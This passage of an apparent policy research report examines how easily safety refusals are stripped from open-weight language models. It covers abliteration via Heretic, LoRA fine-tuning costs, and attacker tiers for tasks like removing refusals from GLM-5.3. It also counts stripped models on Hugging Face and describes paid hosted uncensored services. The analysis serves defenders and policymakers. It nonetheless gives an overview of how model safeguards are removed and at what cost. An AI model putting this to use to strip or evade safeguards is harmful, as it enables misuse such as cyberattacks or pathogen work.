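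Moving abliteration to the bottom tier would create the opposite problem, because the researchers who discovered the refusal direction would get the same grade as a hobbyist who runs Heretic. Keeping the hobbyist among the ordinary users avoids both problems, provided that the grader also keeps a separate list of what the available tools can do for ordinary users. Someone who can adapt Heretic to a model it doesn't support is a skilled developer.

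A developer that says its model withstands ordinary users should state which public tools it tried and when. That standard became much harder to meet between October and December 2025, although the users themselves had hardly changed.

### Are newer models harder to strip?

Removing refusals could require more skill again if developers made them harder to remove. Some practitioners say that this is already happening and that the original technique increasingly fails on recent models. In November 2026, Young tested this claim on five pairs of models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Each pair had an older and a newer release from the same developer. Young edited every model with several methods in Heretic, giving each the same nominal search budget, then gave the edited models 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used. An automatic judge counted the remaining refusals.

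Newer models were not always harder to strip of refusals. After edits that remove one or more directions, the newer model in a pair kept between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than the older one. With a method that doesn't look for a direction, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more.

Much of this spread may be noise. Young ran most of the edits only once, and estimated from repeated runs on two small models that the standard deviation from chance alone was about 9 points. Only one increase in the four main pairs clearly exceeded that noise under both ways Young modelled it. Results also depended on the prompts. In one pair, the newer model kept 49 points more refusal on requests for malicious code but 7 points less on four public test sets, so a developer that tested only one kind of request could have reported either a large gain or a small loss.

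Young's figures also don't show the most an attacker could achieve, because each method had a limited number of attempts. Of eight stripped models that other people had already published, four refused less often than Young's best version of the same model. In one case, the published copy refused 1.4% of the prompts and Young's refused 14%.

There was some evidence that users can't fully rely on a turnkey tool to check whether its edits worked. Heretic measures its success by counting phrases typical of refusals. Across the edited models, this count differed from the judge's by 7 points on average, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. One edit scored best in its search but left the model refusing as often as before. An ordinary user who trusts the tool's score may not notice such errors, though trying a few prompts would probably reveal a complete failure.

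Defences can widen that gap. *Decoy Direction Optimization* alters a model before release so that comparing its activations on harmful and harmless prompts yields a misleading direction. Young reports that this cut Heretic's success on one model with 8 billion weights from 88.7% to 18%. But a defence against one kind of tampering may not work against another. In another study that Young reviews, abliteration still succeeded 79 to 98% of the time against defences designed to resist fine-tuning, compared with 99% on an undefended model.

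A defence that defeats the current version of Heretic would stop an ordinary user who has nothing else to try, but only until a more skilled person changed the tool. Heretic's second version already uses, by default, a method that doesn't depend on finding a refusal direction, and users needed no new skill to benefit from it because they only had to download the update.

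## Judging what still takes skill, money or equipment

Besides removing a model's refusals, attackers may want to fine-tune it on particular examples, teach it something it doesn't know, or run a model too large for any home computer. Software and rented computers have made some of these jobs much easier than others.

### What fine-tuning toolkits automate

Without a toolkit, anyone fine-tuning a model has to write a training program that fits in the available memory. In ordinary training, the computer stores each weight, the correction it is about to make to that weight, and a running record of past corrections. Together these take about 16 bytes per weight. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, several times the memory of a good gaming graphics card, although the weights alone take up only 16 gigabytes.

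Toolkits get around this mainly with LoRA adapters. Much of such a model consists of grids of numbers, typically 4,096 by 4,096, or nearly 17 million weights each. LoRA leaves the grid unchanged and trains two thin ones, for example 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, then adds their product to the original. The thin grids contain 131,072 numbers in total, 128 times fewer than the original, and only those need corrections and records. The toolkit also compresses the unchanged weights, to about 4 gigabytes in this example, so training fits in a gaming card's memory. People without such a card can rent a data-centre chip by the hour.

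Formatting the training data used to be another source of failure. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show who is speaking, and each family of models has its own layout, called a template. Training with the wrong template produces a model that works badly, with no error message to explain why. A toolkit now looks up the right template and converts the user's examples to it.

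### What toolkits leave to the user

Someone using a toolkit still has to choose the training examples, and bad ones can teach a model the wrong thing. The user also has to notice damage, since a fine-tuned model can sound as fluent as before while reasoning worse. To measure success, the user needs test prompts that were not in the training data and a sensible way to score the answers.

The skill needed to judge a model's replies depends on the goal. Anyone can see whether the model refused, but a person can only tell whether its advice on a laboratory procedure is correct by already knowing the procedure or trying it out.

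In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute wrote that attackers could easily undo even fine-tuning designed to resist tampering, using dozens of training examples and a few minutes. Those minutes are computing time, and don't include the time a beginner would need to find suitable examples and get the training to run.

AI coding agents could shorten that time. An agent writes and runs programs and corrects its own mistakes, so a user could ask one in plain English to set up a training run and fix any errors. Agents can manage long technical jobs. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who set Z.AI's GLM-5.3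 to work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that reads files off a visitor's computer. A routine fine-tuning run is surely easier than finding and combining those bugs.

But neither test had a beginner ask an agent to fine-tune a model or to remove a safeguard, and some agents would refuse to remove one. A trial with novices would be much better evidence. For now, it seems reasonable to assume that a patient ordinary user can get an agent to do the programming, but not that the agent will make up for the user's ignorance of biology in choosing the data.

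### Removing a refusal and adding a skill

How much skill, money and equipment tampering takes depends mostly on whether the model already has the ability the attacker wants. Refusal training and most unlearning leave that ability in place. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

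To add an ability the model lacks, an attacker needs suitable training material, enough expertise to select it, and a way to check whether the model has learned the ability correctly.

GLM-5.3 shows that a capable team can greatly improve one of a model's skills without building a new model. Z.AI started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and said that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows pretraining, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The company let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on real software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, according to Z.AI documentation cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). But Z.AI develops frontier models, so it belongs in the top attacker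 tier of the framework it helped to write.

Hacking also suits this kind of practice, because a computer can check whether an attack on a test program worked, and the model can try again thousands of times. But checking an answer about growing a pathogen takes an expert or a laboratory. Even OpenAI's staff, who deliberately tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, couldn't raise it to the company's "High" level.

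Moonshot, by contrast, tried to keep a skill out of a model. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the weights. Constantin reports that, on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still a far better hacking tool than K3. General programming ability probably explains most of the improvement over K3, since finding a flaw in order to fix it is much of the work of exploiting it.

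Few attackers would bother to train the lost skill back into the model, because it would be simpler to download DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which solves 85.7% of the same tasks according to Moonshot. The benefit of removing a skill from one model therefore depends partly on which models other developers have already released.

### Are the largest models out of reach?

Tse and colleagues argue that a model's size offers some protection. Running the largest models for users and fine-tuning them take a lot of computing power and expertise, so in their view the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind this argument, publishes such models and would benefit if the argument were true. The main evidence against it comes from Anthropic, which sells competing private models and, as Vonk points out, also has a commercial interest.

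A hobbyist with a gaming computer can't run GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for GLM-5.3, and Vonk says the full weights need data-centre hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on a model with nearly 3 trillion weights, which would fill almost 1.5 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, a common level.

Size is a weaker barrier if a smaller model can do the same harm. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.AI's smaller version of GLM-5.3, turned a known Chrome bug into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. Other people also shrink the large models quickly. Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, 2026, and by September 2 one set of compressed copies had 74,544 downloads, according to noze. Those copies were not stripped of their safeguards, and many downloaders may never have got them to run.

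In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, the report on Anthropic's tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that Z.AI had released the model without meaningful safeguards. Removing its refusals cost much less than its size might suggest. According to Vonk, Anthropic's researchers used about 2,200 hours of chip time, worth roughly $4,400. Refusals of clearly harmful requests fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, and the model did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that a practiced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200.

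On a server with eight chips, 600 hours of chip time takes just over three days and 2,200 hours takes eleven and a half. Tse and colleagues allow skilled developers a single server, so by their definitions this job could fall two tiers below a well-resourced actor. That may overestimate what a skilled developer can do, because the full model may not fit on one server and Anthropic's researchers know far more about language models than most programmers do. "Professional team" is a safer grade for stripping the safeguards from a model of this size, though a skilled developer may well manage it.

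Vonk reports that people had posted modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release. The evidence that anyone has modified Kimi K3.1 Pro is weaker. On November 30, 2026, less than four weeks after Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, the Japanese site Local Model Watch listed a copy described as uncensored, but marked the information as unconfirmed.

Retraining all the weights of such a model is much harder. At 16 bytes per weight, 3 trillion weights need 48 terabytes of memory, which takes roughly 400 data-centre chips. At $2 an hour each, the price implied by Anthropic's figures, the chips would cost about $19,000 a day. The attacker would also need engineers who can keep 400 chips working together. Training adapters instead would cost much less, but the attacker would still need good training data.

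The argument from size is therefore right about teaching the largest models new skills, but it greatly overstates what it takes to remove their refusals. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, warned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, and it made no exception for large models. Tse and colleagues also weaken their own argument by pointing out that one team can strip a model's safeguards and release it to everybody else. They also cite evidence that the difference in dangerous abilities between a safeguarded model and a stripped one grows with the model's size, which would mean that stripping matters most for the models that are hardest to run.

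### Renting a stripped model

Ordinary users no longer have to run a large model themselves to use one with most of its refusals removed. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that a startup in Palo Alto began offering such a version of GLM-5.3 on August 31, 2026. Z.AI had published the weights three days earlier.

According to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026), the service launched in September and its plans start at $20 a month. Customers send requests over the internet, as they would to a private model. They don't need a server or to know how to remove a refusal, so hosting eliminates the size barrier for them.

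A spokesperson for the service told Wright that the company's models still won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and that they can't make images or video. But the company advertises the model for offensive cyber work that other models decline.

Hosting also restores some of the control that a developer gives up by publishing weights. Customers can't edit the host's copy of the model to remove its remaining refusals, although they may be able to get past them with prompts. The host can see what customers ask and close their accounts. Mills mentions audit logs as a feature for business customers, but it is unclear whether the company itself looks for misuse. Attackers who can't risk being observed still have to find their own hardware. A government could also act against a company with an office in California, though Wright notes that no US federal policy requires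 developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

A subscription also doesn't help customers judge whether an answer is right. Mills reports that the company's models have produced step-by-step protocols for culturing dangerous human pathogens, but doesn't say who ran the test or whether a microbiologist checked the results. Most subscribers couldn't check them. The microbiologist in the extremist cell could catch at least some of the mistakes, and for $20 the cell could now use a model it could never have run itself.

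### The lowest tier for each task

These grades are as of December 2026. They cover only skill with models and access to equipment, so an attacker may also need knowledge of biology or hacking. "Large" means about the size of GLM-5.3 or bigger.

| Task | Lowest tier that can do it | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Run a stripped model that fits on a home computer | Ordinary user | Someone else has already done the difficult part |
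| Use a large stripped model through a paid service | Ordinary user | Costs from $20 a month, but the host can see requests and refuses some |
| Remove refusals from a small model that a turnkey tool supports | Ordinary user | The tool does the work, and anyone can see whether the model still refuses |
| Remove refusals from a model that no turnkey tool supports | Skilled developer | Someone has to adapt the tool |
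| Fine-tune a small model to undo refusal training or unlearning | Skilled developer | Toolkits handle memory and formatting; an ordinary user with a coding agent might manage, but this needs testing |
| Run a large model privately on rented hardware | Skilled developer | A compressed GLM-5.3 fits on one server; Kimi K3.1 Pro may need a professional team |
| Remove refusals from a large model | Professional team | Anthropic spent about $4,400; a skilled developer may be able to do it |
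| Retrain all the weights of a small model | Professional team | Tse and colleagues place full fine-tuning in this tier |
| Retrain all the weights of the largest models | Well-resourced actor | Needs hundreds of chips and engineers who can run them together |
| Greatly improve a model's hacking skill | Well-resourced actor | Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3; a smaller team might achieve a smaller gain |
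| Teach a model hazardous biology that it never learned | Well-resourced actor, if anyone | Needs hazardous data and experts to check the answers |

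## Counting modified models on public hubs

Anyone can run a model with its safeguards removed once it is published, so a defender needs a rough idea of how many are available. Figures for Hugging Face range from about 600 in 2024 to more than 15,000 in September 2026. The number grew, but the figures also differ because people counted different things.

10a Labs described each step of its count, which covered Hugging Face repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. A repository is a folder that holds a model's files and description. Several repositories can hold the same weights, so the totals are not counts of distinct models.

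### Finding candidates

Nobody can test every model on Hugging Face, which had 700,000 language models by June 2024. Lin and colleagues, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, allow at least ten minutes to install each one, so one computer would need more than thirteen years for the installation alone.

Researchers therefore search names, tags and descriptions for words that producers tend to use. 10a Labs searched for 43 terms that strongly suggest a model has been stripped of its safeguards and 12 that suggest it only in context. Some of the terms were Chinese or Japanese. It also collected everything that 15 prolific producers had published and searched the hub's datasets. In total, it found 17,727 candidates.

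10a Labs collected everything from those 15 producers, including models that can't be identified as stripped from their names. It would probably have missed the same models if less active producers had published them under the same names. Production may therefore look somewhat more concentrated in its data than it is.

The choice of search terms can greatly change the count. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used 18 search patterns, including "uncensored", "unlock" and "roleplay". Searching for "roleplay" can inflate the count, because a role-play model may just be an ordinary model trained to stay in character, and it may refuse as often as before. A search limited to models that Hugging Face marks as not for all audiences would undercount, because only 16.5% of the models that Lin and colleagues classified as uncensored had that mark.

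### Sorting the candidates

10a Labs had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, sort the candidates into five groups.

| Group | Repositories | Share of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 | 28.1% |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 | 66.1% |
| Merges | 547 | 4.4% |
| Malicious datasets | 178 | 1.4% |
| **Total kept** | **12,360** | **100%** |
| Discarded as irrelevant | 5,367 | |

The discarded repositories make up 30.3% of the candidates (5,367 of 17,727). This share reflects how loose the search was, not GPT-5's error rate, which 10a Labs did not measure. GPT-5 went through the candidates once, and nobody compared its decisions with a person's, so there is no estimate of its precision (the share of kept repositories that belonged there) or its recall (the share of relevant candidates it kept).

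Lin and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.3 to classify models from their descriptions and compared its answers with human labels, which gives a rough idea of how often such sorting goes wrong. Llama got 85% right, with a precision of 88%, while simple keyword matching got 74% right. At a precision of 88%, about 1,450 of 10a Labs' 12,360 repositories would not belong in the count. GPT-5 is a stronger model and probably did better, but its task was also harder because it had to separate originals from copies as well as stripped models from unstripped ones.

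Sokhansanj collected 8,608 repositories up to September 9, 2025, using fixed rules to keep only models that generate text, but did not check each one for signs that someone had removed its safeguards. If 30.3% of the repositories were irrelevant, as in 10a Labs' search, about 6,000 would be left. The true figure could be well above or below that, because the two searches used different terms.

### Learning from links between models

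Many model descriptions contain too little information for any classifier to classify the model. A producer may write nothing about refusals but name a training dataset that other people may know is full of harmful answers. Lin and colleagues built a method based on such clues.

They collected 17,104 models and 1,309 associated datasets, with data up to July 1, 2025. They then drew a link wherever one item came from another, for example because somebody had compressed a model, merged it or fine-tuned it on a dataset. They also turned each item's description and other details into a long list of numbers. A neural network then combined each item's list with those of its neighbours:

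*h′*(*v*) = Σ *α*(*v*, *u*) · *W* · *h*(*u*)

Here *h*(*u*) is the list for a neighbour *u*, and *W* is a grid of learned weights. The score *α*(*v*, *u*) sets how much that neighbour contributes to item *v*'s new list, *h′*(*v*), and the scores for all of an item's neighbours add up to 1. A final step turns *h′*(*v*) into a probability that the model is uncensored. If a model with a vague description descends from two uncensored models, its new list will resemble theirs, and the network will probably label it uncensored too.

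The researchers trained the network on 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 censored ones and 171 datasets that people had labelled. Using both links and descriptions, the network correctly classified 98.9% of the labelled models held back from training. A simpler method that only passes labels along the links got 87% right, and Llama, which used only the descriptions, got 85%.

The 98.9% probably overstates how well the method works on the whole hub. The uncensored examples came from a directory of such models or were tagged "uncensored", and the censored ones came from official organisations that described their safety training. Models between those extremes are harder to label, and the test contained few of them.

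The network classified 11,598 of the 17,104 models as uncensored. But Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them. Their total includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral released without safeguards and which therefore doesn't belong in a count of models that had them removed.

### Do the models comply?

Producers apply labels such as "uncensored" themselves, and only testing can show whether they are accurate. From the 8,608 repositories, Sokhansanj picked 20 models that looked modified and could run on a local computer, and added five unmodified models for comparison. Each model received 50 prompts on subjects such as crime, bias and disinformation. GPT-5 judged the answers, and on a sample of 300, its judgments matched Sokhansanj's own labels 99.3% of the time.

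The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. 10a Labs cites 74.1% for the modified models, a figure from an earlier version of the study.

Some of the prompts would be harmless in most countries, such as one asking for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which conflicts with Chinese content rules. The 80% figure is therefore a poor measure of how readily the models help with serious crime. But on the prompts that asked for harmful instructions, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

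The result can't be extended to all 8,608 repositories. Eighteen of the 20 modified models have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, so the test provides almost no evidence about repositories that turned up in the search because of the word "roleplay".

Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the models that their network had classified as uncensored. These models answered 69% of harmful prompts, while 22 censored models answered 23%. The researchers counted any reply without a known refusal phrase as an answer, a shortcut that Young found to be off by 7 points on average.

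Models can score higher when a tester removes the safeguards. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that the security company Alice used Heretic on six models, which then complied with 96 to 100% of 110 dangerous prompts. The three studies used different prompts and scoring, so the gap may mean little. But some published models probably still have part of their safeguards, because many producers used older methods and nobody checks their work before they upload it.

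### Originals and copies

10a Labs found 8,164 compressed copies and 3,471 originals, or about 2.4 copies per original. Excluding one account with 192 originals and roughly 1,800 copies lowers the average to (8,164 − 1,800) ÷ (3,471 − 192) ≈ 1.9.

The calculation also assumes that every copy came from one of the 3,471 originals. Some copies may have come from merges, from models published before 2024, or from originals that have since disappeared.

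Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern about eight months earlier, when 75% of the models they identified were compressed copies. An estimate of how much tampering goes on should exclude these copies, but they should count when estimating how easily an ordinary user can find a stripped model. A copy that runs on a laptop is more useful to that user than the original, and it stays online if the original is deleted.

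Both 10a Labs and Sokhansanj found mostly small models. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion. The counts therefore mainly describe models that a gaming computer can run, and the developer of a model as large as GLM-5.3 can learn little from them about its own.

### Dating the models

10a Labs dated each repository by when it appeared on Hugging Face, not by when the search found it. That is the right choice for measuring growth, but the count still misses repositories that people deleted before the search. Older repositories had more time to be deleted, so the count is probably too low for the early months and makes growth look faster than it was.

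The deletion of a single account can remove hundreds of models. After 10a Labs finished collecting its data, an account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face. A search a few months later would have found about 7,200 copies, an average of 2.1 per original, instead of the 8,164 that 10a Labs found. Longpre and colleagues, who studied downloads across the whole hub, also included only models still online when they collected their data.

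10a Labs' averages don't show whether output was already climbing steeply when Heretic appeared. Sokhansanj's monthly figures show growth slowing in the months before September 2025, which Sokhansanj suggests happened because developers were releasing fewer notable models to modify. That makes a steep climb just before Heretic less likely and strengthens the case that Heretic caused most of the November jump. The evidence is indirect, though, because Sokhansanj's figures mix originals with copies.

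### Why the totals disagree

Journalists have mostly relied on Hugging Face's own labels. NPR reported in May 2026 that the hub listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July there were more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic. An online catalogue of abliterated models claimed more than 15,000 in September, from over 3,600 authors.

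| Count | Date | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 2024 | Models listed as abliterated | About 600 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models without proper safeguards, including copies and some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models that match any of 18 search patterns, including copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets from January 2024 onwards | 12,360 |
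| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Over 6,500 |
| Online catalogue | September 2026 | Abliterated models, including every compressed copy and some fine-tuned models | Over 15,000 |

Sokhansanj's total is 26% lower than Lin and colleagues' only because the two counts use different definitions. Sokhansanj's data ran ten weeks later, while the hub was growing, which would have raised the total.

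The two figures from NPR come closest to measuring growth alone, because both count models with the same label. But part of the tenfold increase reflects a change in how producers modify models. Abliteration only became known in 2024, and some producers who now use it might previously have fine-tuned their models and called them "uncensored".

Growth appears slower in 10a Labs' figures, which cover all methods. At its average of 89 originals a month, producers would have published about 1,070 in 2024. By early March 2026 the total was 3,471, a little over three times as many. The real increase was probably larger, since output in 2024 was likely below that average.

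The July count of 6,500 covered three labels, while the May count of 6,000 covered only one, so the difference doesn't measure growth over those two months. 10a Labs had found 11,635 originals and copies by March, far more than either count. The most likely explanation is that the journalists' figures cover only models with particular tags, while 10a Labs also searched for other terms and collected whole accounts.

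Growth could easily account for the gap between 10a Labs' count and the catalogue's. In early 2026, people were uploading between 879 and 1,077 stripped models a month, including copies. Six more months at the lower rate would have brought 10a Labs' total to about 17,600, so a figure of 15,000 is plausible.

The catalogue's author count is harder to explain. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and 24% of the producers were also redistributors, which makes about 1,800 accounts. Six months at the recent rate of about 92 new producers a month would add around 550, but the catalogue has over a thousand more authors than that combined total. New redistributors may make up some of the difference, but the catalogue may also include many small accounts that 10a Labs missed.

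Comparing the lists themselves would help to settle this. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for two lists of models:

total ≈ (models on list A × models on list B) ÷ models on both lists

If one list had 10,000 models, another had 8,000 and they shared 5,000, the estimated total would be 16,000. That would probably be too low, because researchers who search for similar words miss similar models. But it would give a figure for how many models the searches missed, which no published count does. Sokhansanj has already put the data for one such list online.

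Joining counts from two different studies into a trend is also a mistake. Lin and colleagues found 872 new uncensored models in March 2025, about the same as 10a Labs' lower monthly figure for early 2026. Together, those numbers suggest that almost nothing changed in a year, but 10a Labs' own figures show that the output of originals nearly quadrupled after Heretic.

### A small share of a large hub

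*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found 2,669,509 public models on Hugging Face on February 28, 2026, within days of the end of 10a Labs' count. Without the datasets, 10a Labs' total is 12,182, or 0.46% of the public models on the hub. Originals alone make up 0.13%.

Counts at other dates also put the share at around half a percent, though their definitions differ too much to show that it is stable. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were at most 0.43% of the more than two million models online in September 2025. By late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models, and the catalogue's 15,000 would be 0.47% of that total.

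That percentage depends heavily on what else is on the hub, which includes image and speech models as well as abandoned experiments. Wu and colleagues found that half of the 1.9 million repositories that were at least six months old were smaller than about 300 megabytes. They excluded these because repositories without model files tend to be small. If half of the newer repositories are also below that size, and nearly all stripped models are above it, stripped models make up about 0.9% of the larger repositories.

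Neither percentage measures risk. A user who searches for "uncensored" gets the stripped models and never sees the other three million.

### What downloads show

Hugging Face publishes each repository's download counts for the past 30 days and for all time. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open language models, relies mainly on cumulative downloads to measure adoption, but downloads are a weaker measure for models stripped of their safeguards.

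Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories, 837 of which had no figures. Alibaba's official Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million at the time. Stripped models were therefore far from dominating the hub, but those with figures averaged about 5,500 downloads each, which is still considerable.

Lin and colleagues report a much higher average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. Much of that total comes from their definition. Seven of their ten most downloaded models are official Mistral releases or early models from the GPT-Neo and GPT-J families, which nobody had modified to remove safeguards. Together, those seven had about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total. The study's most striking figure, almost 20 million downloads for a single model, is for the official Mistral-7B-v0.1.

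No one can convert these numbers into a count of people. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different users made the downloads, and someone who starts a new rented server every day may download the same model 30 times a month. A company that offers a stripped model as a paid service may download it once and then serve thousands of customers.

Automatic downloads also make download counts harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues compared downloads with likes, which a person has to give deliberately, across 66,909 models. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. Many heavily downloaded models therefore have few likes.

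Alice's claim that altered models have had "millions of downloads" is believable, but Orr doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. The post also refers to "millions of open-source models recently downloaded", which confuses the number of downloads with the number of models.

Recent download figures for individual models are higher than the older averages suggest. In late October 2026, Hugging Face listed one compressed and stripped language model with 1.73 million downloads, apparently for the past month. All the repositories Sokhansanj counted had 43.1 million lifetime downloads combined. Either far more people now use stripped models or far more software downloads them automatically, and the listing doesn't show which.

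Daily download records would make such changes easier to follow. *The ATOM Report* has recorded total downloads for every public model each day since July 2025. Records like these show when a model became popular, and they remain even if someone later deletes the model.

Counting copies can overstate how much people use compressed models, which made up 47.5% of the repositories Sokhansanj counted but only 10.1% of the downloads. Sokhansanj concludes that most users prefer uncompressed models. But Hugging Face's figures don't include compressed models that people download elsewhere, such as from the registry of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. According to 10a Labs, 43% of the applications built on stripped models mention Ollama, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

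### Other hubs and private copies

10a Labs did not search ModelScope or Gitee, two Chinese platforms. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. These copies make stripped models easier to find and harder to remove, but they don't add to the number of originals.

Nobody has counted the modified models that exist only on hubs other than Hugging Face. Sokhansanj expects few, because those hubs are much less popular and the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope. That expectation is reasonable for 2025, but the number could grow if Hugging Face began to remove many stripped models. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face took down one in October 2026 whose producer had advertised it for cyberattacks, while thousands of others stayed online.

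Private copies are a bigger gap in the counts. Someone who runs Heretic at home and keeps the result doesn't appear in any count, and an attacker has good reason not to publish. Orr reports that by April 2026, Heretic's page on the code-sharing site GitHub had 17,800 stars and people had made 1,781 copies of its code. A month earlier, 10a Labs had found only about 1,055 accounts that had ever published a stripped model by any method. Starring a page takes one click, and many of those people may never have run the program. But if one in ten did and kept the result, they would outnumber the accounts 10a Labs found.

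## Finding out who makes and spreads stripped models, and why

Nearly everything known about people who strip models comes from those who publish the stripped models. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of the producers, or about 250 accounts, were also redistributors.

### Many small producers, a few large redistributors

Most producers (61%) published only one stripped model, while the 22 most prolific accounts made 31% of the originals. 10a Labs doesn't describe the accounts in between, but subtraction gives a rough size for that group.

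| Producers | Accounts | Originals | Share of originals | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published one model | About 644 | About 644 | 19% | 1 |
| Published more, but outside the top 22 | About 389 | About 1,751 | 50% | 4.5 |
| Top 22 | 22 | About 1,076 | 31% | 49 |

The middle group made half of all originals. If the top 22 accounts had never existed, more than two thirds of the supply would still be there.

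The busiest producers tend to specialise. One works mainly on Chinese models, and another runs Heretic on one model family after another. A third has fine-tuned models on data without refusals since January 2024, nearly two years before Heretic came out.

Redistribution is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies, and the largest alone made 36%. That account describes itself as a team and runs a partly automated process. Anyone can ask it to convert a model, and its public request page has about 3,000 discussions. The second account chose models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". The third converts almost anything and has published more than 26,000 models of all kinds.

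The third account also says it belongs to the first account's team. If so, a single team made 40% of all the compressed copies. Redistributors have little need to coordinate with producers, since they can take whatever a producer has made public.

10a Labs calculated what share of each redistributor's output was stripped models, to gauge how far redistributors seek them out. It reports 80% for the largest account, 74% for the second and 6% for the third. But the third account published 364 stripped copies, which is only 1.4% of its 26,000 models, so 10a Labs probably left many of that account's ordinary models out of the calculation. It may have done the same for the largest account, which would make 80% too high. The second account's choice of keywords is better evidence of intent than any of these percentages.

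The top five also includes two smaller redistributors: a community of about 4,000 people who convert models for Apple computers, and a three-person conversion service. Both look even less like campaigners against safeguards.

Downloads are concentrated too. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of providers, a group that includes both producers and redistributors, accounted for over 60% of downloads, and the top 20 providers for nearly 86%. (10a Labs miscites the 60% as a share of models.) Most downloads therefore come from a couple of dozen accounts, even though more than a thousand people make stripped models.

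### What the toolmakers say

There appears to be no published survey of producers. 10a Labs set out to cover motives as well as numbers, but its data record what accounts published and contain little about why. The other evidence on motives comes from a few interviews, the descriptions that producers write for their models, and research on users, who may want a stripped model for quite different reasons from the person who made it.

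Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the German programmer who wrote Heretic, gave the longest explanation of his motives. He has since died, according to NEWSru.co.il's *В Индии найден мертвым создатель инструмента для снятия ограничений с моделей ИИ* (2026). He called safety training "censorship". In an interview with NPR, he objected that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also argued that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, they would keep their power forever. In his view, criminals use AI simply because it is a tool.

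His conduct fits these views. He released Heretic for free and was working to keep it available in case the big platforms removed such models. But he speaks only for himself, and the people who ran his program may have had no political views about it.

Stokel-Walker reports that Weidmann told Transformer, an AI news site, that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else. That is a fair description of what the edit is meant to do, but some stripped models also encourage the user. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that he had seen them call a plan to build a bomb a great idea. The most likely explanation is that developers train chatbots to be cheerful and encouraging, and the edit removes refusals without changing that tone.

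Andrew Arditi, who led the 2024 research on the refusal direction, was less sure whether Hugging Face should host abliterated models. Transformer put him among the undecided researchers, and he said he felt "a bit torn". He and his colleagues had published their method as a finding about how refusal works. The two people who did most to make abliteration possible and easy therefore had different reasons, and neither was trying to help criminals.

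### What users want

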